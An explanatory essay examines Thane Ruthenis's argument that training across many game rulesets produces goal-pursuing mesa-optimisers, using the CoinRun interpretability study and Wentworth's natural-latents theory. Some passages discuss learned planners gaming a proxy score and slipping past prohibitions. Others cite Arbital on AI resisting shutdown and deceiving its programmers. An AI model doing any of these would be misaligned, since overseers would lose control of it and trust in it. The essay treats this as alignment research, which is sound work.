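# Is goal pursuit what successful heuristics have in common? Consequentialism and agency as natural abstractions

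## Heuristics, goals and optimisers: the background

A computer program that learns from experience can become good at a task by accumulating responses that worked before, or by learning to work out, case by case, which action will bring about a given result. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, disagree about when training produces each.

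Suppose engineers train a program on a thousand small video games. All the games use the same grid of coloured tiles and the same five buttons, but they have little else in common. In one game, the left button moves a figure left, red tiles kill it, and the player wins by reaching a door. In another, the left button turns a tank, red tiles are fuel, and the player wins by surviving for a minute. The program repeatedly receives the screen image and presses a button until the game ends and gives a score.

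A game's *ruleset* specifies which actions exist, what they do, and what counts as success. Moving the walls does not change the ruleset. Thane Ruthenis notes in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (2022) that CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use for experiments, generates new levels but keeps the same rules. A program that learns on CoinRun can therefore encounter any number of levels under a single ruleset.

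At first the program presses buttons almost at random. After each batch of games, a *training process* slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program so that presses that tended to precede high scores become more likely. Gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, adjusts them this way. Natural selection is also a training process in this broad sense, with reproduction as the score. Two programs that press the same buttons at the same moments earn the same score, even if they compute those presses differently.

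The program's *policy* is the whole mapping from what it has observed to what it does. Different kinds of machinery can produce this mapping, so a lookup table and a chess grandmaster both have policies. A *heuristic* is one piece of such machinery, a stored response to a kind of situation, which the system uses without predicting or comparing outcomes. "If the border is blue and a red tile is one step away, jump" is a heuristic. (Programmers also use the word in a different sense, for the rough scoring rules inside a chess engine.) A policy made up of a hundred thousand heuristics, plus cues for when to use each, could play all thousand games superbly.

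### Behaviour and mechanism

Suppose the trained program wins nearly every game. Anyone watching will soon say that it jumps *in order to* reach the door. This description helps predict the program's next move, but it conflates two claims. The first is that the program reliably reaches the door. The second is that an internal process predicted the jump would lead there and selected it for that reason. Writers on AI use "consequentialism" for both, and they don't mean the moral theory of that name.

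Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, reserves the word "consequentialist" for something that acts because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. To qualify, the game program would need to forecast what follows if it jumps and what follows if it waits. The forecasts would have to differ in something it ranks, such as reaching the door, and the ranking would have to determine which button it presses. Without the ranking, the program would only be a simulator, and without the forecasts it would have no way to bring about the endings it prefers.

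As a contrasting case, Arbital describes a program that learns Pong, an early video game in which a paddle returns a ball. Such a program may not predict what will happen if the paddle moves up. It repeats moves that won before. These moves still tend to win because the ball bounces as it did in training, so an observer can explain them fairly accurately by their results. Arbital calls such a system *pseudoconsequentialist*. A rat that has learned the turns of a maze may be another example, since the turns lead to the food as long as nobody moves the walls.

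If the paddle's controls are reversed, the Pong player still presses "up" when the ball is high, the paddle goes down, and the player keeps losing until more training has overwritten the old responses. A player that plans would probably lose the first point too, since its predictions are now wrong. But if it can revise its predictions during play, seeing the paddle move the wrong way once may be enough to correct them, and it can then choose the correct button without any relearning.

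Arbital draws the same contrast on a larger scale, between natural selection and a planner. Selection has no model of webs or flies. It kept the DNA of spiders whose webs had caught prey, and the result looks like the work of a designer who wanted the spider to eat. Birth control shows the difference between selection and such a designer. Human DNA reflects an ancestral environment in which sex led to children, and selection did not promptly respond when people learned to separate the two. A planner that wanted as many descendants as possible would have responded as soon as it learned about birth control.

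Natural selection also produced human beings, who plan, so a process without foresight can build something that has it. Conversely, an engineer who foresees the result can build a very simple device that has no foresight.

### From the thermostat to the trip to Oxford

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that reaches the same kind of outcome across varied conditions, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour. *Internal search* is a computation inside a system that generates candidate actions or plans, predicts their results and ranks them by an objective. An *optimiser* is a system whose actions result from internal search. Alignment researchers call it a *mesa-optimiser* if training produced the search, rather than a programmer writing it by hand.

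A thermostat shows goal-directed behaviour in a limited sense. The room settles near twenty degrees whether somebody has opened a window or lit the oven. But all the device does is close a switch when the temperature reading falls below a threshold. This works because an engineer foresaw that closing the switch would heat the room. If someone wired the switch to a cooler by mistake, the thermostat would chill a cold room indefinitely, since nothing in it represents what the switch does.

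The bacterium *E. coli* is a harder case. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). When a sugar cube is dropped into a tray of these bacteria, they converge on it. Each cell is so small that its readings of the sugar around it are very noisy, so it tracks the trend over time. It does this using phosphate groups that attach to and detach from a sensor molecule on its surface. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration is rising, but if the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction.

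This is search in a sense, but the cell tries a direction by swimming in it. On this description, no part of the process predicts where a direction would lead before the cell takes it, so the bacterium is not an optimiser in the sense above. Wentworth was interested in the gap between how biologists describe *E. coli*, as gathering information and making decisions, and their models of it, which are simple dynamical systems. Nobody has a good method for getting from the model to the description. He saw the same gap in neural networks, where people talk about goals but the network itself is an enormous array of numbers.

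The mechanism in a chess engine is easy to see because programmers wrote it explicitly. The engine generates moves, predicts the replies, ranks the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. The rules of chess serve as its *world model*, the information it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The engine is an optimiser because it chooses its moves by search. An optimiser can still contain many heuristics, and many engines use stored rules of thumb to judge the positions where their lookahead stops.

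A program's play alone would not reveal this. People can describe a weak chess program by its habits, such as pushing pawns or fighting for the centre. According to Arbital, such descriptions become less useful as the program improves, until the main thing anyone can know about its next move is that the move will help it win. A reader questions this in a comment under the article, imagining two superhuman engines that an expert could tell apart, one as daring as the champion Mikhail Tal and the other as defensive as Tigran Petrosian. The two views are compatible if several moves often win equally well, because style can then decide among them. In either case, an observer learns that the engine wins, but an impossibly large table of memorised winning moves would win too.

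A person planning a trip does what the engine does, but over a much wider field. She goes to the airport only because she wants to be in Oxford. She may plan backwards, reasoning that being in Oxford requires a flight and the flight requires being at the airport, until she reaches something she can do this morning. In a longer chain from Arbital, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money rents a car to fetch milk from the supermarket. The engine predicts only what happens on the board, but her predictions cross from one domain to another, and when a strike closes the airport she looks up the trains. She also locks the front door on her way out without thinking about the consequences, so she too combines habit and search.

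### What survives at a distance

The term "natural abstraction" in Ruthenis's title comes from Wentworth, who tries to explain why different minds should end up with the same concepts. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. Some are much better than others. The 2023 review *Natural Abstractions* points out that discarding information at random would most likely lose something crucial and keep a good deal that is useless.

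Ruthenis illustrates the idea with a door across the room. The door's atoms fluctuate constantly, but the environment in between wipes out that information before it reaches a person on the far side. She can still see whether the door is open or closed, its shape, and its material. Somebody examining it up close with an electron microscope gets different information, and a taxi driver looking for the house needs none of it. The right summary therefore depends partly on the observer's position and purpose, though her wishes don't affect which information reaches her across the room.

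Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) addresses why so few of them do. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. By the end the words are usually gone, though the length of the message may have survived. Each step can lose information about the original but cannot restore it, so in the long run only information that the steps pass on almost perfectly survives. For example, a thermometer some distance from a hot toaster can still give information about the toaster's temperature, despite the many layers of air between them, because the air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount that one can correct for.

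Facts that survive in this way also tend to be readable in many places. For example, nearly any patch of a wooden door shows that the door is wood. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth set out to show that the information that survives at a distance is the same information that appears in many places. *Natural Latents* later refined this idea to require a summary with "all and only" the information that the parts have in common.

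An abstraction is *natural* if many different observers would converge on it because of how the information in the world is arranged. One example from the AXRP interview is the water bottle on Wentworth's desk. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but its position can be given with about six numbers, plus a few more for the lid. Wentworth claimed in the interview that many kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans use, and that they mostly come from information relevant at a distance. His theorems bore on the last claim, but he told Filan that the mathematics did not yet address which minds would converge.

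Agency also fits Wentworth's framework less easily than a bottle does. He grouped it with mathematical abstractions, such as information, and conceded in the same conversation that his framework was bad at handling them. Extending the framework from objects such as doors to goals therefore needs a separate argument. Ruthenis argues that a thousand sets of game-specific tricks have winning in common, so their natural summary is a procedure for winning under any rules. He uses "agency", "consequentialism" and "optimizer" as names for that one thing. Philosophers use "agency" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act.

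### The thousand-and-first game

Training may never reveal whether a program uses heuristics or search. Two programs could both win all thousand games, perhaps even with the same button presses. One has a bundle of heuristics for each game and a set of cues for picking the right bundle. The other works out the rules of whatever game is on the screen and searches for a way to win. The difference could appear in a new game where red tiles are the prize and touching the door means defeat, because the first program has no bundle for that game.

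Faced with a new game, the program with the bundles of heuristics matches the screen to the most similar game it trained on, jumps over the red tiles and heads for the door, which is the wrong response. Ruthenis predicts this sort of failure for a collection of specialists under a manager that chooses among them, but expects a single program that trained freely on all the games to handle a new one without further training. These are predictions, not experimental results. A large stock of heuristics would presumably also handle the new games that resemble old ones.

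The clumsy failure may be the safer kind. An optimiser can stay competent under new rules, and how it uses that competence depends on how it ranks outcomes. Suppose that in all thousand games, winning coincided with a rising number in the corner of the screen. Training then can't distinguish a program that ranks outcomes by winning from one that ranks them by the number. If game 1,001 contains a glitch that raises the number without winning, the second program will look for the glitch and be good at finding it.

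Prohibitions also work less well on a planner. When somebody blocks its best route to an outcome, the next-best route is often a very similar one that nobody thought to block. Arbital attributes worrying strategies, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving the programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant domain. A system that isn't a full planner could still avoid the off switch out of stored habit, if avoiding it had helped during training. A planner could do so without that history, the first time it predicted that being off would stop it from winning.

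## The argument from many rulesets

Ruthenis starts from an experiment on CoinRun, a platform game in which the levels change but the rules don't. The player has to reach a coin at the end of each level without falling into lava or touching enemies or circular saws. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game, then examined its internals to see what it had learned. At every step, the network used one small image of the screen, with no memory of earlier images, to choose which button to press and estimate its chance of reaching the coin. After about two billion steps of training, it failed about one level in 200.

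The researchers traced which parts of the network's internal activity raised or lowered its estimate of success, and what on the screen triggered that activity. One part responded to coins and raised the estimate, while another responded to saws and lowered it. People could also understand the detectors' mistakes. When a curved yellow-brown background shape appeared next to a wall, for example, the network misidentified it as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step.

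Hilton and colleagues then edited the network to remove the saw detector. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. When they instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, it lost about 32% of levels to saws. The detector therefore helped the network avoid saws, but the network must have had some other way of noticing them as well.

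These detectors were all in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns. The researchers found the other four much harder to interpret. The third layer represents the positions of objects, which CoinRun's level generator shuffles. The game has only a few visual patterns, and for these the network seemed to rely on memorised arrangements of colour. The game's dynamics also follow a few fixed rules, and the features that might have reflected them were mixtures of objects that the researchers struggled to interpret.

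This coincidence led Hilton and colleagues to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop features people can interpret, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if its training varied enough at that level. They reasoned that people can interpret only fairly general features, and that training need not produce general features where memorised ones work just as well.

To test the hypothesis, they trained new networks on from 100 to 100,000 levels. The networks trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of test levels drawn from the full range of the game. One of them seemed to have memorised how much time remained in each level by using irrelevant background objects. The networks trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of the test levels too. Two researchers also judged what share of each network's features made sense,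 and the average share rose from 20% to 84%.

The scoring was rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear to them. The paper calls its hypothesis "highly unproven".

### From varied levels to varied rules

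In *Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, Ruthenis extends the hypothesis from objects to rules. If varied layouts produce general detectors for objects, then varied rules might produce general machinery for dealing with rules. He thinks the unreadable parts of the CoinRun network are heuristics that work only in CoinRun, and that they formed because the game's rules were fixed.

He combines this with the *universality hypothesis*, which says that neural networks converge on similar features when they learn from similar data. Chris Olah, who guided the CoinRun study, had made this hypothesis a foundation of his own research. For example, image-recognition networks reliably develop detectors for stripes at particular angles, even when they train on different sets of pictures, and at least one kind of biological neural network has them too. Ruthenis identifies such features with Wentworth's natural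 abstractions. A network would then acquire only the natural abstractions that its task requires. The CoinRun network learned to pick out saws and coins, but not a general method for dividing a picture into objects.

The CoinRun study gives this step only indirect support. It measured whether people could interpret the features, and an uninterpretable layer might contain either game-specific tricks or a general procedure that nobody could decipher. Ruthenis also writes that nothing outside the third layer makes sense, which is a stronger claim than Hilton and colleagues made. Hilton and colleagues never varied the rules, and they pointed out that measuring how little CoinRun's rules vary would require a wider class of games for comparison.

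In one failed attempt, they retrained the network on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated artwork, hoping that it would develop richer visual features, but saw no noticeable improvement in their method for picturing those features. They suspected that small clusters of pixels were still enough for the network to play the game. If so, variety helps only when it affects the task, and a thousand games would have to differ in ways that affect how to win. Ruthenis accepts this and writes of diversity relevant to the objective.

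The more recent *Witness* (2026) describes training a model on puzzle games with fixed sets of levels and then testing it on new layouts of the same games. The gains carried over, and the researchers concluded that they could stop adding layouts and concentrate on varying the rules. This result seems to differ from that of the CoinRun networks that memorised 100 levels, perhaps because the puzzle model could already complete a few levels before this training began. The test covers only new layouts under familiar rules, so it doesn't show how the model would cope with new rules.

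*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small study, looks for readable features in an agent that learned to sort shapes into buckets under two different rules. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components, picked out features for particular moves under particular rules. One was active when the agent successfully put a square into the second bucket. This fits the diversity hypothesis, but the two rules were closely related, and an agent with only two rules to learn can store a set of responses for each.

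### A thousand specialists and one generalist

Ruthenis imagines a thousand agents, each trained on a single game, and a manager that looks at the screen and decides which of them should play. The group has every skill that one agent would learn from training on all thousand games, so Ruthenis regards the one agent as a compressed summary of the thousand.

Ruthenis expects compression because separate heuristics take up memory. Suppose, for illustration, that the heuristics for one game take up a thousand numbers inside a network, and that a procedure for working out the rules of any game and winning under them takes up a hundred thousand. With ten games, the separate heuristics need a tenth as much space as the procedure. With a hundred games the two need the same space, and with a thousand the heuristics need ten times as much. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had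 already sketched a toy model in which diverse environments favour search for a related reason, and Ruthenis says that his argument essentially restates some of that paper's conclusions.

However, a network could save memory without learning a general procedure for winning. If fifty of the games involve jumping over gaps, fifty specialists can share one jumping routine, and many more can share a way of recognising walls. The memory argument shows that a thousand entirely separate bundles would be wasteful, but not that the saving would continue until only a general procedure is left.

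Ruthenis uses the theory of abstraction to argue that it does. He compares the specialists' heuristics to the door's atoms in his example of the door across the room. The training games, whose rules change from one to the next, correspond to the air. The distant person corresponds to the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce, which measures how badly a system has done.

The details of any one heuristic help in its own game but not in most others, so they don't survive when the rules change. Good performance is what affects the loss in every game. The natural summary of the specialists is therefore "something that wins given a ruleset". Ruthenis then says that this summary describes something that picks actions that lead to low loss "because they lead to low loss", and concludes that it is an optimiser.

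The argument moves from a fact about behaviour to a claim about mechanism when it uses the word "because". "All thousand specialists win" is a true and very compact description of them, but someone who knows only this can't play any of the games. A single agent that replaces the specialists needs to contain whatever produces the wins.

Ruthenis half admits the problem in a footnote, where he worries that he is abusing the terminology and defends his usage with an example from arithmetic. Somebody who notices that 1 + 1 = 2 × 1 and that 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 can abstract to *n* + *n* = 2*n*. This is closer to what he needs, because the formula gives back both original sums and handles new ones. But the formula exists because the sums share a structure. A thousand games may or may not share enough structure for a compact procedure to win them all, and we can't tell which from the fact that every specialist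 wins.

### One world as many games

Most AI systems don't train on a thousand unrelated video games, so Ruthenis needs a reason to expect the same pressure elsewhere. His reason is that one world can be described at many levels. Chemistry, psychology and geopolitics all depend on fundamental physics, but governments behave so differently from molecules that skill in predicting one is little help in predicting the other. Moving between levels is therefore rather like moving between games.

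The same thing happens in mathematics. Mathematicians treat the cosine function as an object with its own properties and forget most of what it is built from, though in principle they could work everything out from a short list of axioms about sets. According to Ruthenis, every new definition or reusable theorem adds another such object, and whole fields such as calculus and topology grow out of these objects.

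In the comments, he gives a more concrete case, in which a general-purpose model receives a description of every atom in the Solar System and has to predict roughly where the Earth will be over the next year. The model could simulate every atom, which would take an enormous amount of computation. It could also treat each planet as a point mass and use a standard method from astronomy, with almost no loss of accuracy. To use the simpler method, it has to translate the question about the Earth from a description in terms of atoms to one in terms of point masses.

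The number of levels in a real problem is also not known in advance. The player of a thousand games meets all of them in training, whereas a scientist may discover an unexpected set of rules halfway through a project. Ruthenis concludes that stored responses can't be enough here, because nobody could have stored responses to rules nobody had met. The system has to learn the new rules as it goes, and he asks how it could tell whether it was doing well "without the inner notion of a goal to pursue".

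As a check he calls "non-rigorous", he considers human evolution. Two leading explanations of human intelligence are that it helped people pass on cultural knowledge, such as how to make specialised tools, and that it helped them scheme against one another. Under either explanation, evolution would have favoured people who could adapt to new rules.

He does not discuss an important difference between the thousand games and the many levels of one world. A new game may change what counts as success. When an engineer moves from chemistry to the strength of a bridge, the objects and their behaviour change, but she still wants the bridge to stand. A system in a world with many levels therefore needs flexible models, but this is weaker evidence that it needs to handle arbitrary goals.

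Ruthenis nevertheless concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will be a mesa-optimiser, even if its makers teach it only mathematics. He grants that preventing this may be possible in theory, but expects the resulting system to need far more computing power or data and to be unable to discover new levels of description for itself. He predicts that mesa-optimisers will end the world long before more limited, tool-like AI can save it.

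### How a planner might grow out of habits

The first post does not explain how training could turn a bundle of heuristics into an optimiser through small adjustments. Ruthenis wrote a sequel in June 2022 to fill the gap. He labelled it "highly speculative" and said the detailed story was bound to be wrong, since nobody had observed such a process. He was more confident in two of its premises: that efficient performance across many domains requires the ability to handle any environment, and that this ability requires optimisation inside the system.

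The story is about a program that plays platform games. At first it has fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches or moving right when the goal is to the right.

Next, suppose that the height of a jump varies from level to level. The program learns to try a jump at the start of each level and adjust its movements to the result. Ruthenis regards this as a trivial kind of learning, because jump height is a single number that varied during training, and a stored formula can give the right adjustment for every value.

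The next change, which is harder for the program to handle, is that in some levels the jump button also fires a shot. The levels contain enemies that the player should shoot, vases that it shouldn't break, and ceilings with spikes. Jumping near a vase is now a mistake, and so is shooting at an enemy from under the spikes. The program could memorise an adjustment for each such combination if there were only a few, but with a great many it has to try things out during play and keep what works.

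At this point, according to Ruthenis, a goal has to appear inside the program. To keep what works, the program needs a measure of success, and the training process doesn't provide one during play. That measure might be winning, or something that merely correlated with winning in training. Ruthenis already calls the program an optimiser, although it doesn't plan. It would not yet be one under the definition that requires internal search, since it tests its adjustments by acting, as *E. coli* does.

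Experiments during play can be fatal, so it would be better for the program to do some of them internally. It already has heuristics for when to jump and when to shoot. With even a crude model of how spikes and vases respond, it can test the two actions together before using them in play. At first this model might describe platform levels in general. But parts of the surroundings can combine in new ways, such as poisoned spikes or an enemy inside a vase, so the program comes to build a model of the particular level from familiar parts. It can then plan by testing whole sequences of actions in that model and carrying out the one with the best predicted result.

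In the last stage, the planner and the old heuristics often lead to different actions, and early on the program usually follows the heuristics. Further training gives more weight to whichever has been more useful. The planner also leads the program into unfamiliar situations in search of better results, and the heuristics work worst there. So the planner becomes still more useful, gains more weight, and eventually rewrites or overrides most of the heuristics. Ruthenis sees something similar in human history, in which planning created societies and technologies that instinct had never prepared anyone for.

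Each of the early steps is plausible if the environment contains too many combinations to memorise. The planner's takeover is less certain, because training gives the planner more weight only if its departures from the heuristics score better during training. A program that already wins nearly everything using heuristics would gain little from a slower method. Ruthenis lists the balance between heuristics and planner as something that can vary between agents, though he expects the planner to dominate in the long run.

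He also suggests that agency is just a collection of heuristics for building models, making plans and training better heuristics. If so, the contrast he began with is less sharp, because there may be no clear point at which a bundle of heuristics becomes an optimiser. He concedes that even two of his early stages would be hard to tell apart from the outside. One possible sign of the more advanced stage is that the program experiments with an unfamiliar object even after its training is over and the numbers inside it no longer change.

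### Objections from readers

Some of the dispute under *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* comes from the word "optimizer". When a reader asked what it meant, Ruthenis answered that an optimizer is a very advanced algorithm for learning how to learn, which can pick up the rules of effectively any environment and perform well there. This definition excludes a chess engine, even though it searches through moves and ranks the results, and includes a system that masters any environment by pure trial and error, even if it never predicts anything. A fully general AI is almost by definition an optimizer in this sense, but it doesn't follow that the AI compares plans by their expected results.

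One reader agreed that people will build optimizers in Ruthenis's sense, but asked what would make them goal-directed. Why would such a system consider a large range of plans for the real world, including plans that kill everybody, and choose among them by their consequences? Ruthenis replied that a general system could translate its original goal into any environment it found itself in, but conceded that a mathematics engine would not necessarily treat the real world as the place where it had to achieve its goal.

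Another reader asked how a system that had only ever done arithmetic could become an optimiser over anything beyond arithmetic, however much computing power it had. Ruthenis replied that he had been speaking poetically about calculators and meant general theorem-provers, which might have to invent whole fields of mathematics to solve a hard enough problem. This narrows the claim considerably, to systems whose tasks require them to master unfamiliar rules.

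Another comment addresses his question of how a system could know that it was doing well. Games normally have rules for winning, which a player can learn along with the other rules. A program could therefore get its goal from each new game. It would need the ability to pursue a goal, but it wouldn't need a goal of its own that stayed the same across games.

A reader also objected that no system could be both fully general and fully efficient, comparing the idea to a square circle. In the Solar System example, the model becomes efficient by discarding nearly everything about the atoms, so it can no longer answer questions about them. Ruthenis could reply that a general system can choose a different description for the next question, but choosing takes extra computation, which a specialist that always treats planets as points avoids. In the same exchange, he concedes that a system trained only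 for this task could learn just one fixed translation. His argument therefore depends on tasks being too varied or too unpredictable for specialists.

### Four claims

To get from a thousand sets of tricks to an AI that pursues its own goal in the world, Ruthenis needs four claims:

1. What successful heuristics have in common is the goal they serve.
2. A single system that succeeds under enough different rulesets contains machinery for pursuing goals.
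3. The goal it pursues is success in training, or something close to it, and this goal carries over to new settings.
4. The system acts on that goal throughout, overriding its heuristics when they conflict with it.

A shared goal is an obvious candidate for what the specialists have in common, since training shaped them all to win. But they may also share more ordinary things, such as ways of telling a wall from the background or a tendency to avoid fast-moving objects. If these account for most of the overlap, the best summary of the specialists would be a library of common tricks.

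The claim about machinery depends heavily on what counts as "enough" rulesets. Ruthenis speaks of thousands but gives no threshold, and the number of games can be a poor guide, since a thousand games with different artwork but the same underlying logic would amount to roughly one ruleset. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), a paper about training AI agents in many environments, argues that researchers mostly measure surface variety, such as differences in task descriptions, which may not match the variety of abilities a model learns.

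A system could have the machinery for pursuing goals but pursue the wrong one. For instance, some agents trained on CoinRun run to the far end of the level and ignore a coin that researchers have moved elsewhere. A system could also have the machinery but no lasting goal, like the program that takes its goal from whichever game it is playing. A system trained on mathematics would have a reason to interfere with things outside mathematics only if it had a goal that persisted from one setting to the next.

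Ruthenis supports the claim about overriding heuristics, unlike the others, only with the speculative story in the sequel. A system might plan when it meets something unfamiliar and otherwise run on habit, as people mostly do. Some of its habits might even block plans that would serve its goal, just as disgust at stealing can stop a person before she has worked out whether she would get away with it.

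## Is the goal really what the heuristics share?

Ruthenis's claim that successful heuristics have their goal in common needs a precise definition of "in common". When he made it in 2022, Wentworth's theory of abstraction offered several candidate definitions but few finished proofs, as Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner pointed out in their 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*. *Natural Latents*, a 2025 paper by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives a definition that anyone can check in a particular case.

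### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell want to know when one person's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob observe the same things and make the same predictions, but they may explain what they see with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Two models can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent, whatever it is, contains enough information to work out hers.

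Suppose that what they observe comes in two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ *mediates* between the parts if they are independent for anyone who knows its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ then accounts for everything we can learn about one part from the other. For example, the early rolls of a loaded die help someone predict the later ones unless they already know the die's bias, so the bias mediates between the early and later rolls.

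A latent is *redundant* if any single part is enough to work it out:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part Xᵢ

H is entropy, which measures remaining uncertainty in bits. An unseen fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a known fact has none. ε is the allowed error, which is zero in the exact case. The material of a wooden door is redundant in this sense because nearly any patch of the door shows that it is made of wood.

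A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because any region with a great many molecules gives almost the same reading. It is also a mediator because the molecules move chaotically, so someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of a distant one. The speed of a single molecule isn't a natural latent, since nobody could recover it from the other side of the container.

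The paper's main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through the mediator, so anything that can be learned from each part alone must be in the mediator too. In the exact case, suppose that Λ mediates, and that Λ′ can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. For a fixed value of Λ, the two parts are independent, so the values of Λ′ worked out from them are independent too. But those values are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Fixing Λ therefore also fixes Λ′.

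Alice therefore gets her guarantee if her latent is natural and Bob's latent mediates. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions guarantee this. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each accounts for whatever it shares with the other. Alice's latent therefore has to be determined by X₁ alone and by X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information.

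The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch nearly always shows which side won the first, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first winner remain. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the winning side, or about 0.12 bits.

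Many systems have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if a system's parts obey some strict constraint, such as having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent.

### A goal worth one bit

The following example is invented for this report. A laboratory trains one specialist for each of a thousand games. Every game has a red tile, a blue tile and two buttons. The laboratory tosses one coin to decide whether to reward all the specialists for reaching red or for reaching blue. Reaching the chosen color is the goal, G. It then tosses a separate coin for each game to set the button layout, Rᵢ, which determines whether the left button leads to red or to blue. After training, each specialist has a single heuristic, hᵢ, either to press left or to press right.

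| Goal G | Layout Rᵢ | Heuristic hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| red (0) | left leads to red (0) | press left (0) |
| red (0) | left leads to blue (1) | press right (1) |
| blue (1) | left leads to red (0) | press right (1) |
| blue (1) | left leads to blue (1) | press left (0) |

In symbols, hᵢ = Rᵢ XOR G, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Now suppose an observer who doesn't know how the first coin fell examines the specialists. Let each part be a heuristic together with the layout of its game, (Rᵢ, hᵢ). The observer can infer the goal from any single pair. If the left button leads to red and the specialist presses left, the goal is red. G is therefore exactly redundant. It also mediates, because once the observer knows the goal, only the layout of each game remains unknown, and the laboratory set the layouts with separate coins. So G is an exact natural latent over the pairs.

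Without the layouts, the observer has only a list of a thousand button presses. A press of the left button is equally likely under either goal, so it leaves a full bit of uncertainty about G, as do all thousand presses together. G does mediate between the presses, but only because they are already independent of one another.

Ruthenis's thousand agents may therefore have nothing in common if we consider only their responses. The goal summarises the heuristics together with the rules they operate under. This fits his own wording fairly well, since he proposed summarising them as something that wins "given a ruleset".

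It also limits his argument about memory to players that can read the rules or work them out by experiment. The thousand presses are as random as a thousand coin tosses, so no compression method can store them in fewer than a thousand bits on average. A player that can see the layout on the screen, however, needs to store only the XOR rule and one bit for the goal.

### When the goal drops out

Suppose that the laboratory skips the first coin toss and always rewards red, and that the observer knows this. G then has only one possible value and zero entropy. It still satisfies both conditions, as any constant would, but it tells the observer nothing new. This is uncomfortably close to Ruthenis's case, in which training pushes every specialist towards winning and everyone knows it. We already know from how the specialists were made that they all win, so examining them adds nothing to that knowledge.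 The goal becomes informative again if the observer doesn't know what training rewarded, or which goal the specialists learned when several fit the rewards.

A different problem arises if one of the games has both tiles behind the left-hand door. Its specialist presses left under either goal, so its choice leaves a full bit of uncertainty about G, and redundancy fails. No other variable is an exact natural latent for the thousand games either, because it would have to explain why the other 999 specialists agree and also be readable from this specialist's choice, which carries no information about theirs.

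Grouping the games can solve this. Wentworth and Lorell do something similar with 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, and get better results by treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large parts. Suppose each game has an even chance of being ambiguous. A batch of ten games then fails to reveal the goal only if all ten are ambiguous, so the average remaining uncertainty is 1/1,024 of a bit. Grouping doesn't help if every game is ambiguous, as in ordinary CoinRun, where reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always coincide.

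The specialists may share something besides the goal. Suppose the laboratory tosses another coin, S, to decide whether they all learn to dodge enemies by jumping or by ducking, and every specialist's behaviour shows which. An observer who knows the goal and sees one specialist jump can now predict that the next one will jump too. Mediation by G fails between any two specialists by exactly one bit, which is the information in S. The natural latent is now the pair (G, S).

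G is still redundant here, so by the theorem every mediator must include it. But the goal is only half of what the specialists share. If they shared a hundred independent skills of this kind, the goal would be one bit out of 101. The rival summary, a library of common tricks, can therefore be mostly right even though a complete summary also includes the goal.

Skills drop out of the summary in the same way as goals if every possible group of specialists would have them. An observer who already assumes that any game-player can tell a wall from the background learns nothing from seeing another one do it. So the summary's content depends partly on what the observer already knows.

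### The observer's model and the network

The theorem is about an observer's model of the heuristics and doesn't show what a network contains. One network could look up each press in a table, and another could combine the layout on the screen with a stored colour. If they play identically, G is a natural latent over the layouts and presses in both cases, but only the second network uses a stored goal to choose its button.

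Even that network would not be an optimiser, because it applies a fixed formula to two bits and never compares possible actions. A system can contain a variable for its goal and use it in every decision without planning.

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect different systems to use the same natural latents, but present it as an intuition. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict some parts of the world from others through a narrow channel has reason to store it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must cope with losing any one input has reason to track it.

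Both reasons apply well to an observer trying to predict one specialist from another. They apply less directly to a network that plays the games, because it isn't rewarded for predicting specialists. The network would need the goal only if using the goal helped it press the right buttons. According to *Natural Abstractions*, no theorem as of 2023 showed that a process such as training or natural selection makes systems converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth himself has described convergence as mainly an empirical claim.

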